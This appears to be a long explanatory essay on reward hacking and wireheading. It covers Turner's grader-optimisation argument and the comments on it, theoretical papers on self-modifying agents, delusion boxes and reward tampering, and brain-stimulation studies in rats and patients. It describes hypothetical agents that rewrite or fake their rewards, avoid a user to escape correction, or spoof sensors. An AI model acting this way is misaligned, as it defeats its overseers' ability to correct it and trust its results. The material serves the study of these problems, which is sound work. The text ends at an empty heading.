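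The picture that a face classifier scores highest can look nothing like a face. Suppose a simple classifier adds one point for every eye-shaped patch. If every photograph in its training set shows either one face with two eyes or no eyes at all, it sorts them perfectly. But the highest-scoring picture would be one covered in eyes. Real classifiers are more complicated but have a similar weakness. Training adjusts them to separate the pictures in the training set and barely constrains their output for very different pictures. DeepDream, a program that altered pictures to strengthen a classifier's response, produced nightmarish images.

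Despite this reply, Grace's observation is still good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated human concept well enough to produce typical examples. But it doesn't show that the machine can rank every possible example correctly, which it would need to do if a powerful planner were searching for the highest-ranked one.

A third commenter suggested combining the two abilities. Some image generators use a classifier to steer them towards the kind of picture somebody wants, while a model of what pictures are normally like keeps the result realistic. A planner could similarly favour good plans among the realistic ones. The second commenter objected that this method gives up some quality for typicality. The loss is small for faces because they are common in photographs. But the commenter predicted that if the generator had learned only from pictures without faces, it would be difficult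 or impossible to steer it to a good face. A planner with the same design might be unable to come up with good plans that are very different from what people have done before.

The same problem can affect the actor-critic systems described earlier. Another commenter pointed out that if people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving. If the actor keeps training against that critic, it can learn behaviour that the critic overrates.

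### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner (2022) argues in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* that it is a mistake to look for an evaluator that can withstand this kind of search, and that designers should instead avoid building agents that want high evaluations. He calls the design he opposes grader optimisation, whether the evaluator is the agent's own or somebody else's.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. If she could decide what he cares about, she could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

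At first, value-child and evaluation-child behave much the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans slightly higher if they bring her son near him. As evaluation-child comes to understand her better, he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. If he became superhumanly intelligent, he might work out that his mental model of her gives a rating of 10 million to writing a strange series of symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, when a good day usually gets 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for the symbols, because writing them wouldn't involve hard work.

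Evaluation-child searches for whatever his model of his mother rates highly, and he doesn't need to interfere with her brain to do this. The same could happen with an evaluator that no longer exists. Turner gives the example of an agent that wants plans Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while. The agent can't manipulate Einstein, but it can still look for plans that would have misled him.

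This is also why Turner doesn't think evaluation-child's goal is just a slightly inaccurate version of value-child's. He imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But a superintelligent AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making plans would probably make none, because it could get high evaluations more easily in other ways. He is about 95% confident that people won't train an evaluator that can withstand a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the planner.

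Turner doesn't think people are grader-optimisers just because they often score plans. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using his evaluation to find something fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. A grader-optimising sister would look for the most persuasive brochure, since it would give her a highly rated plan.

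Turner also uses value-child's first day at school to show how someone could plan without aiming for a high evaluation. The boy's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He wants to pay attention in his maths class, but he predicts that if he stays, he will still be daydreaming about the game there. His brain traces the expected daydreaming to the conversation, so he asks a friend about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He has evaluated staying and leaving, but he leaves to learn more in class, not to have a plan he rates highly.

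### A planner that asks where a thought would lead

Turner has written a rough program for an agent that wants diamonds. The agent begins with a plan to do nothing and predicts how many diamonds would result. Its plan generator then produces five possible changes to the plan. The agent predicts the consequences of each and makes the first change that would lead to more diamonds, then generates five more. When it can't find an improvement, it acts on the plan.

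The agent can use the same method to decide what to think about. Suppose it can spend the next hour either improving its process for making diamonds, which it expects to produce 100 more of them, or imagining, in detail, a superintelligence that argues for some other plan. It predicts that the superintelligence would persuade it to rate that plan at a million diamonds, but that the plan would produce none. An agent that wants diamonds compares 100 with 0 and works on its process, while one that wants a high evaluation compares 100 with a million and starts imagining the superintelligence.

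The sister's choice about the drug had the same structure, except that the drug would change her evaluator, whereas the persuasive argument is only an input that the evaluator scores incorrectly.

The check works only if the agent can predict that it would make a mistake. A commenter called tailcalled imagines that value-child reads some popular neuroscience and learns that brain surgery can cure various conditions. He decides that surgery could make him more hardworking, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner accepts that this could happen, but claims that value-child isn't looking for such errors and would want to avoid them, whereas evaluation-child looks for them on purpose.

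He also thinks that one of a person's values can mislead another. Someone who wants a gold-plated laptop might dwell on how buying it would help the economy, so that the purchase also appeals to her altruism. People usually call this motivated reasoning. It makes the difference between the two children less clear in practice, because a person's desire for one thing can lead her to look for thoughts that distort her evaluation of another.

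### Is it enough to consider only a few plans?

Turner says he usually considers at most three plans, which should keep his errors small. Wei Dai, one of his commenters, objects that this is still picking the highest-scoring plan, just from a smaller set. People who search no more widely than Turner still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Dai suspects that an AI would have to search as much as a whole human society to be as capable as one, and might come across dangerous ideas just as often.

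Turner replied that most of these cases involve someone deliberately trying to deceive people. Dai agreed that some did, but thought that many strange religions and philosophies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner then said that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed. This concession is important because his case for ordinary planning depends on such thoughts being rare among the plans an agent considers.

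Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the related objection that considering only two or three plans doesn't provide any safety in itself, because those plans must have come from somewhere. This also applies to Turner's program, which can evaluate 1,000 changes before it acts if it goes through 200 rounds of suggestions. Repeated small improvements can accumulate errors that raise the score, although the figures in the table don't apply directly because the changes aren't 1,000 independent plans.

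Turner answers that what an agent cares about also affects which plans occur to it. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have paid attention to different things and learned from different experiences, so they come up with different ideas and judge them differently. An agent whose training rewarded it for obtaining diamonds should mostly think of ways to obtain diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings would have learned many tricks for getting them. This seems plausible, and it would make traps much rarer among the plans the diamond agent thinks of. But it depends on how the agent was trained as well as what it wants.

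Dai also worried about competition, because he expects an AI that holds back in its search for the best plan to lose to one that searches as thoroughly as it can. Turner thinks the opposite is more likely, because an agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort protecting its evaluator against the plans its own search turns up. The table partly supports both of them, since comparing 1,000 options was better than comparing 10, but comparing a million was much worse. The best amount of searching depends on how common the traps are and how well the planner can avoid them, and neither Dai nor Turner had figures for these.

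### Values that are slightly wrong

Shah mainly objects that Turner compares a faulty evaluator with a value that the designers have instilled successfully. He agrees that value-child would be safe if his mother got his values right, but says she might instead have produced an almost-value-child, who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

The same could happen with diamonds. Suppose the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for a plan that produces the pictures. The agent could come to value the pictures. Or they might reward it when it is thinking about pretty, transparent stones, and it could eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. In both cases the agent would be sincerely pursuing what it values, so checking whether a line of thought would lead to fewer pictures or less quartz wouldn't help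 the designers.

Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions, which he calls a shard. Someone who likes candy might reach for it when she sees it, plan to get some when she is hungry, and salivate when she hears the word. If she stopped salivating at the word, she would still like candy. An evaluator used in an unlimited search has much less room for error, because one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

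Byrnes points out that this applies to more than values. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns and took a weighted average of their grades would work just as well without a few of those patterns. Shah adds that designers should worry more that a whole value is about the wrong thing than that a small part of it is missing.

Byrnes also questions whether Turner's design removes the conflict between planner and evaluator. If a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that wants diamonds, the AI's concept of a diamond may differ from hers. When the AI acts on that difference, she sees it exploiting an error, while the AI sees a brilliant new way to make diamonds. The conflict remains, but it is between the AI and its programmer rather than inside the AI.

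This objection is strong as a point about AI design but weaker as a point about what an agent wants. The quartz-making agent values something in the world, although it is the wrong thing. Its designers would be no better off than with a grader-optimiser, but the agent would have no wish to deceive its own evaluator.

Shah also thinks evaluators could be better than Turner assumes. An evaluator that sees only a finished plan might approve making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, without knowing what the sequence does. One that could inspect the reasoning behind the plan, or the AI's whole training history, would be harder to mislead. It could also reject any plan that made the AI more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Turner thinks this wastes effort, because one part of the system would be searching for plans that mislead another part designed to avoid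 being misled. Shah answers that designers who instil values face the same struggle during training, when they have to notice that the diamonds are only pictures.

After a long exchange, Turner guessed at how hard each of them thought the two approaches were:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Build an agent that aims at an evaluator's output | Very, very hard | Hard |
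| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Build an agent that acts on values of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

The table records their opinions, and neither of them had an experiment that could show who was right. In the table, they disagree mostly about how difficult each approach is, and much less about whether an agent could aim at an evaluator's output.

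### What makes something a grader-optimiser?

Shah also asked why Turner's own program isn't a grader-optimiser. It generates changes to a plan, evaluates them, and keeps those that score higher. That looks very much like trying to get a high output from the evaluator.

Turner answered that his program evaluates plans by how many diamonds they would produce, whereas a grader-optimiser would evaluate them by the output its diamond evaluator would give. Shah replied that both numbers come from a prediction made inside the agent. If the diamond evaluator were good enough to give low ratings to plans that would mislead it, an agent that aimed at its output might still produce plenty of diamonds. Turner admitted that he was somewhat confused about the exact distinction and had relied on examples to convey it. He offered several definitions but didn't think any was sufficient.

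Byrnes gives a clearer account, starting from his near-tautology that people do what their brains rate highly. It doesn't follow that people think about how to get high ratings and do whatever achieves that. Byrnes says hedonists do this, but people in general don't. On his account, an agent's goals correspond to parts of its world-model. If an agent wants diamonds, its goal is in the part that represents diamonds, whereas a grader-optimiser's goal is in the part that represents an evaluator, its own or somebody else's, giving a high score. Both kinds of agent can choose plans by scoring them.

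Turner said he had expected to find a disagreement with this but hadn't really found one. He and Byrnes later attributed much of their earlier dispute to unclear writing, and Turner added a note that not all planning that uses an evaluator is "grader optimisation". Byrnes's account also explains why a few lines of code don't settle the matter. They don't specify what the number represents to the agent, because that depends on the world-model.

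It doesn't remove every difficulty. Shah asks what it could mean for an agent to be wrong about its own values. An agent that wants diamonds might discover a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and it would then have to work out how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Shah sees little difference between this and protecting an evaluator from errors. Another commenter replies that the agent does this thinking because it wants diamonds, so it has a reason to be careful about changing its concept of a diamond. That seems right, but an agent can want to be careful and still not know where the boundary is.

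Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggests that an agent's evaluator is an attempt to approximate some ideal set of values. The agent can then predict that a very wide search would find plans its evaluator overrates, and give a low score to the plan of searching that widely. It can also replace its evaluator with a better one. Dai objects that he doesn't know what his own ideal values are, so he can't say what his evaluator is approximating. Turner doesn't believe that people have an ideal set of values behind their ordinary ones. If he is right, a person can still notice that she would regret being taken in by a brochure, but she has no final standard for checking all her scores.

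### Soares on the diamond proposal

Instead of grader optimisation, Turner proposes taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value them. Soares doubts this would work. If all the training concerns diamonds, he says, the result will be an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, the trainers have to put it in situations where it needs to think, and rewards there will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently.

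He also expects any goal related to diamonds to be a mixture. The agent might value glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to diamonds. These occur together in training, but a powerful agent could pursue one without the others.

Soares's most important objection concerns reflection, in which the agent examines its own values and tries to resolve conflicts between them. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some of them could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this in herself might decide to care more about distant people, or less about the people in front of her. She won't necessarily side with the stronger feeling. A person may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but on reflection side with the unease. Soares sees no argument that an agent with many values,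 only some of them about diamonds, would end up wanting to make as many diamonds as possible.

Turner had anticipated part of this. He imagined Soares suggesting that as an agent becomes more intelligent, it will in effect consider more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. He answered that an agent who cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that led it to deceive itself. This is a good answer if the agent already cares about diamonds and can predict the effects of changing itself. But Soares's objection is that the agent's concern for diamonds may be only one value among many, and the others could guide the changes too.

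Soares adds that the original diamond problem was to build an AI that would definitely maximise diamonds, even in an idealised setting with unlimited computing power, because solving it would teach people how to aim an AI at a chosen target. He thinks training an AI with diamonds and hoping for the best wouldn't teach them this, even if it worked a little.

His criticism damages Turner's proposal as a way to make an AI want a particular thing, but does much less damage to the distinction between the two children. An agent with a jumble of values about glitter, stones and memory is still different from one that wants a high evaluation, and only the second has a reason to search for its evaluator's mistakes. Dai's objection limits what follows from this, because an agent that never looks for mistakes will still choose overrated plans, and will do so more often if it searches widely where traps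 are common.

The difference should appear when somebody offers to correct a mistake. Suppose the sister has chosen the clinic with the impressive brochure, and a friend who is a doctor offers to look at the clinic's results. If she wants her brother to recover, she should accept, even though the answer may lower the score of her best plan. She would have a reason to refuse if she wanted a high-scoring plan for its own sake. People sometimes put off that conversation for weeks, but they may fear how bad news would feel while still wanting the treatment to work, so the delay is only weak evidence that they wanted the score itself.

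## Would an agent that could rewrite its own score choose to?

A misleading brochure makes the sister's evaluator give a wrong answer, while the drug from the first section would change the evaluator itself. To decide whether to take the drug, she has to score a future in which she would score things differently, and the answer depends on whether she uses her current evaluator or the one the drug would produce.

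Suppose an agent has a sick brother, and his recovery is worth 10 to her and his continued illness 0. His condition has worsened, so he now has a 10% chance of recovering without treatment and a 70% chance with it. If she pays for the treatment, she will find out whether it worked. A drug would hold her score at 100 but leave her beliefs about him accurate. False reports would convince her that he was well, provided she also forgot arranging them.

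| Option | How he will really be, by her present values | How she will believe he is, by her present values | What her score will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Drug | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 100 |
| False reports | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 10 | 10 |

She pays for the treatment if she chooses by how he will really be, arranges the reports if she chooses by what she will believe, and takes the drug if she chooses by her later score. All three ways of choosing use the same predictions about each option's effects, so more information about the drug wouldn't make them agree.

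### Three chess players that can rewrite their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can change their own utility function. At each step t, the agent chooses an ordinary action and its next utility function, uₜ₊₁. The utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor.

One example is an intelligent program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its options.

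A hedonistic agent judges each future step with the utility function it will have by then. If hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, it maximises the expected value of

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + …

An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both judge every step with the utility function they have now:

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + …

The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing moves as it does now even if it changes itself, while the realistic agent expects its changed self to choose them.

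Suppose the program plays one game per step, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. It currently wins 60% of its games, which is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. If it typed the command, it would have no reason to play well and would win only 5%.

| Agent | Value of leaving its utility function alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
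| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal, because no total can exceed 1 / (1 − γ). Afterwards, it might care only about surviving to keep receiving its score and stopping anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent calculates the same values whether or not it changes itself, so it could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent is safe in that, if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimally by its original utility function. It might rewrite itself to run faster, but not to stop caring about chess.

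This is a more careful version of an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals. The theorems support his claim only for agents that foresee exactly what each change to themselves would do and judge those effects by their present goals.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that the realistic agent does well by its original utility function, because it is defined as maximising that function. So the theorem is useful to someone deciding how to build an agent, but it doesn't establish whether the sister is realistic and will refuse the drug, or hedonistic and will take it.

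### The delusion box

A realistic chess program keeps its utility function but might still give it false information, for instance by altering the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

The same weakness affects a design that Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher, described in 2011. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward from outside and tries to get as much of it as it can. Dewey's observation-utility agent has no reward signal. It carries its own function U, which gives a utility to every possible history h of its actions and observations, and it picks the action a with the highest

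Σ P(h | a) U(h)

Rewriting U wouldn't help this agent, because it uses its current U to evaluate the future in which U has been rewritten. For this reason, Demski offered the design as a remedy for the easy form of wireheading in his discussion of pointers to value. But U depends on observations, which an agent can fake. If the sister's U gave 10 to any history that ends with good news about her brother, a history ending with the false reports would also score 10.

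In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to change what the world sends into anything else. They asked which of four agents would use it.

The reinforcement-learning agent would choose to rewrite its score, by programming the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it assigns probability P to having such a box and expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box if P is greater than 1 / (2 − r̄). For example, if r̄ is 0.5, it will use the box if it is more than about 67% sure that the box exists.

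The goal-seeking agent would also use the box, and on much weaker evidence. As in Dewey's design, the agent has its own utility function, but it judges from observations alone whether it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box could show it the right observations in one step and reaching the real goal would take ten, the agent would use the box even if the probability that the box exists were only slightly more than 1 in 512.

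A third agent tries to predict its observations correctly. It programs the box to output something predictable, so it doesn't need to understand a complicated world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would want. It looks for observations that rule out as many theories about the world as possible, and it can't learn much from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't consistently use the box, and conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems optimistic, since an agent that wanted only knowledge would have no particular reason to care about anyone's health.

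The agents also differ in how much they can still see after deluding themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and can still see everything else, much as the sister would know the truth about her brother while on the drug. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they lose sight of the world, just as the false reports would hide the truth from her. This difference matters if something in the world can damage the agents. When Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent behaved, under certain conditions, just like an agent whose only aim was to survive.

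These conclusions rest partly on informal arguments. Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" with "arguments" and give proofs only where they can.

### Scoring the model and not the senses

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed a solution based on how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He wants them to be well, and he judges whether they are by consulting his mental model of the world, built from earlier observations. If he watches a film, he sees things that aren't happening, but he uses them to update his picture of a make-believe world, not his picture of the dogs.

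Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns this into a procedure with two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h. It then applies its utility function to the states z that the model describes, weighting each by its probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

For the sister, z is whether her brother is well. If everything she has done and seen implies a 30% chance that he is, the utility is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Her history includes her actions as well as her observations, so if she has arranged for false reports, the model accounts for this and the good news leaves his chance of recovery at 10%. For the reports to work, she had to forget that she had arranged them.

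Hibbard tested the idea on two small artificial worlds in which the agent can overwrite its own observations. In one of them, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets 1 point each time it predicts the variable correctly. If it doesn't overwrite its observations, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it does overwrite them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. An agent with a model-based utility function therefore chooses not to overwrite its observations.

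In this world, the agent avoids delusion because it needs information to act well. Hibbard acknowledges that if the world were fully predictable, an agent that had learned how it worked would place no extra value on continuing to observe it. He also says that two examples aren't a general proof. Still, the formula gives the sister a more basic reason to reject the reports, which is that she already knows they wouldn't make her brother better. That reason doesn't depend on needing information.

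Hibbard also proved that leaving itself alone is one of an agent's best policies, so an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement won't rewrite its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later proved the stronger result that none of the agent's best policies involves a harmful change.

The approach depends heavily on the agent's learned model. If a designer writes a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health, which raises the pointers problem. The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds that an agent with a bad model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

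### When the present values are wrong

A realistic agent protects its values whether or not they are good. If its designers made a mistake in its first utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix the mistake.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

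An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the grid at time t and Θₜ is the reward function it has at that time. It sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy that the paper calls current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with the reward function it has at that moment, so it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It no longer favours switching both rewards to +1, because a future full of diamonds still scores badly under its current function.

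But the agent now has a reason to avoid the user. If it takes into account that its later self will follow whatever function it has then, it can foresee that a corrected self would clear away the rocks to make room for diamonds. That outcome would score very badly under its present function, so it keeps away from the user and goes on collecting rocks.

A second version of the agent plans as if its current function would control all its later actions. It doesn't touch the tiles, because it expects no gain from them, and it doesn't avoid the user. It passes the user on its way to the rocks, the user corrects it, and it then collects diamonds.

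This agent closely resembles the ignorant chess player. In the 2016 paper, the player's indifference to changes in itself was dangerous because it might break something by accident. In the grid, the same indifference lets the user correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

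Both results need assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can see what an agent values, it may want to change its values so that they will trust it. Similarly, a businesswoman might want to become someone who hates breaking promises because that would get her better partners. Her present values would give her a reason to change them.

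Protecting the reward function also doesn't prevent false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Following Hibbard, they suggest that designers could reward the agent for its beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, so the car would have to believe it had arrived to get the reward.

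The agent could still tamper with its beliefs, as the sister would do if she made herself forget. The remedy is again to use the present version. If the agent interprets the future with its present predictive model, and plans as if it would go on using that model, it has no reason to corrupt it. An agent that values its own later beliefs will prefer false reports if it can arrange to be fooled, unless it evaluates those beliefs using everything it knows now. Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent could get a high reward by coming to hold those.

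### Learning values without choosing the easy ones

Designers could avoid locking in a mistake by making the agent uncertain about its values and letting it learn. But an agent whose utility function changes as it learns has a reason to stop learning, because its later self would pursue something it doesn't want now. Dewey proposed giving the agent a set of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has done and observed. As the agent learns, it then finds out more about what it should have wanted all along.

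An agent that learns its values can still influence what it finds out. Its value system can change, as the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* points out, so the question again arises of which version should judge the future. If the agent uses the probabilities it will have later, it may act to "learn" that its values are easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this problem arises for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

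Everitt and Hutter give a worked example with another chess program, which can draw or lose. It assigns probability 1 to a draw being worth 0, 2/3 to a loss being worth −1, and 1/3 to a loss being worth +1. It can also set its reward sensor to always read 1.

The program's best plan is to lose on purpose and rig the sensor to show a reward of 1. It could see that reward after a loss only if losing were good, so it will then be certain that losing is good. By that later belief, the plan is worth 1, compared with 0 for a draw. The program has faked the evidence about what its utility function should be, without rewriting the function.

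Their remedy is to allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the probability of each reward matches the one implied by the agent's current beliefs about its values. Under those beliefs, a reward of 1 after a loss has a probability of 1/3. The altered sensor would raise that probability to 1, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an unaltered sensor is allowed, but its expected value is only 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program keeps the game level.

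Everitt and Hutter proved that under this constraint, the agent values each action using its current beliefs about which utility function is right, though it can still learn from what it sees. They compare this with checking the fridge for milk, where deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing it should. The plan to lose is like looking into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

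In a small experiment with 20 possible states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a faked maximum reward, while under most settings the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with accurate rewards. But the theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and gets one reward, and the designers must first make the agent's beliefs about rewards and values match. The theorem also won't help if the set of possible utility functions includes one in which a high reward reading is good in itself, because that function fits the evidence perfectly whether or not the sensor is accurate.

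An agent that wants to learn its true values may also use harmful methods. In the grid with the rocks, an agent designed to learn what the user wants goes straight to the user. Everitt and colleagues warn that a similar agent might interrogate somebody by force.

### Gandhi's pill and Byrnes's cigarettes

People can't directly replace what they care about, but some of their choices have a similar effect. Yudkowsky's example is the "Murder-Gandhi" pill, which would make Gandhi want to kill people. If he took it, he would probably kill some and be pleased with the result. He refuses because he currently doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee that the pill would lead him to kill.

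The blogger Scott Alexander described a version of the offer that is harder to refuse, in which somebody will pay Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less opposed to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, so he might accept. If he then gets the same offer again, he will be slightly more willing to take it. After enough pills he could be a murderer, although he would have refused to become one in a single step.

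A realistic agent would avoid this because it predicts what its changed self will choose, including any further changes. It would either refuse the first pill or find a way to bind itself before taking it. People often look only one step ahead, so they can gradually lose a value they would never have given up all at once.

Byrnes's decision to avoid cigarettes has the same structure as Gandhi's. If he smoked, he would come to want cigarettes, and by that later score, starting would look like a good decision. But he decides based on his present desire not to crave them, so he never has the experience that would make him want them. He can do this only because he can learn what cigarettes do to people without smoking any. If he had to smoke to find out, he would be like the robot that shorted the wire by accident.

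This is fairly good evidence that people can judge a change in their desires by their current desires, but it doesn't show that they always do. Human scores shift with hunger, tiredness and pain, whereas the realistic agent has one stable utility function to protect. For example, a smoker who has resolved to quit may find late at night that his current desires are all for a cigarette.

Someone who judges by her present values may still take the drug, because those values can include her own feelings. Suppose the sister gives her peace of mind a value of v, in addition to the 10 for her brother's recovery, and that she will have peace of mind only if he recovers or she takes the drug. The treatment is then worth 0.7 × (10 + v) and the drug 1 + v. She would choose the drug if v is more than 20, which is more than twice the value she gives his recovery. A hedonist, who gives his recovery no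 independent value, would take the drug without confusing her present score with her later one. So if the sister refuses, her choice shows only that she values her peace of mind at most twice as much as his recovery.

People with bad values can also protect them from change. A man who despises the people of a neighbouring country might turn down a job there because he suspects he would come to like them. Like Gandhi, he foresees the change, judges it by what he cares about now, and refuses. A commenter in *value learners and wireheading* observes that we call this forward thinking when we approve of the earlier self's values, and self-sabotage when we prefer the later self. The theorems treat Gandhi and this man alike because they take the original utility function as the standard and provide no way to judge whether it was mistaken.

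## What do people choose when they can have the feeling without the thing?

We can prove theorems about what each kind of self-modifying chess program would do if it could have a perfect score, but to learn which kind a person resembles, we need evidence about people who can have a feeling without the thing that normally causes it. A few patients have had this choice, with an electrode in the brain and a button to press. Several hundred other people have answered survey questions about an imaginary machine.

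### Rats and patients with a button to press

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment on 15 rats with electrodes in their brains. Each rat spent several hours in a box with a lever. Pressing it sent a weak current through the electrode, except in periods when the experimenters switched the current off. While the current was on, rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, spent 75% to 92% of their time pressing the lever. One of them pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, but almost stopped whenever the current was off. Electrodes in some other places had little effect or made the rats avoid the lever.

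In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janice Lindy made rats choose between stimulation and food. The rats had two levers for an hour a day, which was their only chance to eat. Some spent so much of that hour on the stimulation lever that they starved.

The starving rats that kept pressing the lever had already felt the current, so they may have come to want the lever the way a child comes to want candy, with no notion of a signal in the brain. Their behavior may therefore not support the payoff reading, even though it seems to fit it perfectly.

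The current may also keep the learning from leveling off. Food stops producing a prediction error once the animal expects it. Suppose each press instead forces an error of 4, whatever the rat expects. At a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's score rises by 2 with every press, to 20 after ten presses and 200 after a hundred, and soon exceeds the score of any food. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that cocaine works roughly like this. His model implies that a cue for cocaine can't block learning about a second cue, because blocking requires the error to disappear. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur, so the model can't be quite right.

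In 1963 Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, described two of the patients he had let stimulate their own brains. The first, a man with narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for his septal area, which helped him stay awake. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and sometimes pressed frantically to try to get there. The second, a man with epilepsy, most often chose a site in the thalamus, even though other sites felt better. Stimulating the thalamus made him feel that he was about to remember something. This irritated him, and he kept pressing to try to catch the memory.

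A third patient, known as B-19, pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took the device away. Heath, his doctor, described him as euphoric. But Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality and wanted the treatment to work, so his description is weak evidence of what the patient felt.

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The current also aroused her sexually, though it didn't bring her to orgasm. At her worst, she used the device all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. In later years she had attacks of anxiety and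 was almost completely inactive.

These cases are few, and doctors publish the unusual ones. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in more than 100,000 people, mainly for Parkinson's disease, and reports of compulsive self-stimulation are rare. That rarity is only mildly reassuring, because most of those electrodes are in other parts of the brain and patients usually can't turn up the current as they like.

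### Wanting without liking

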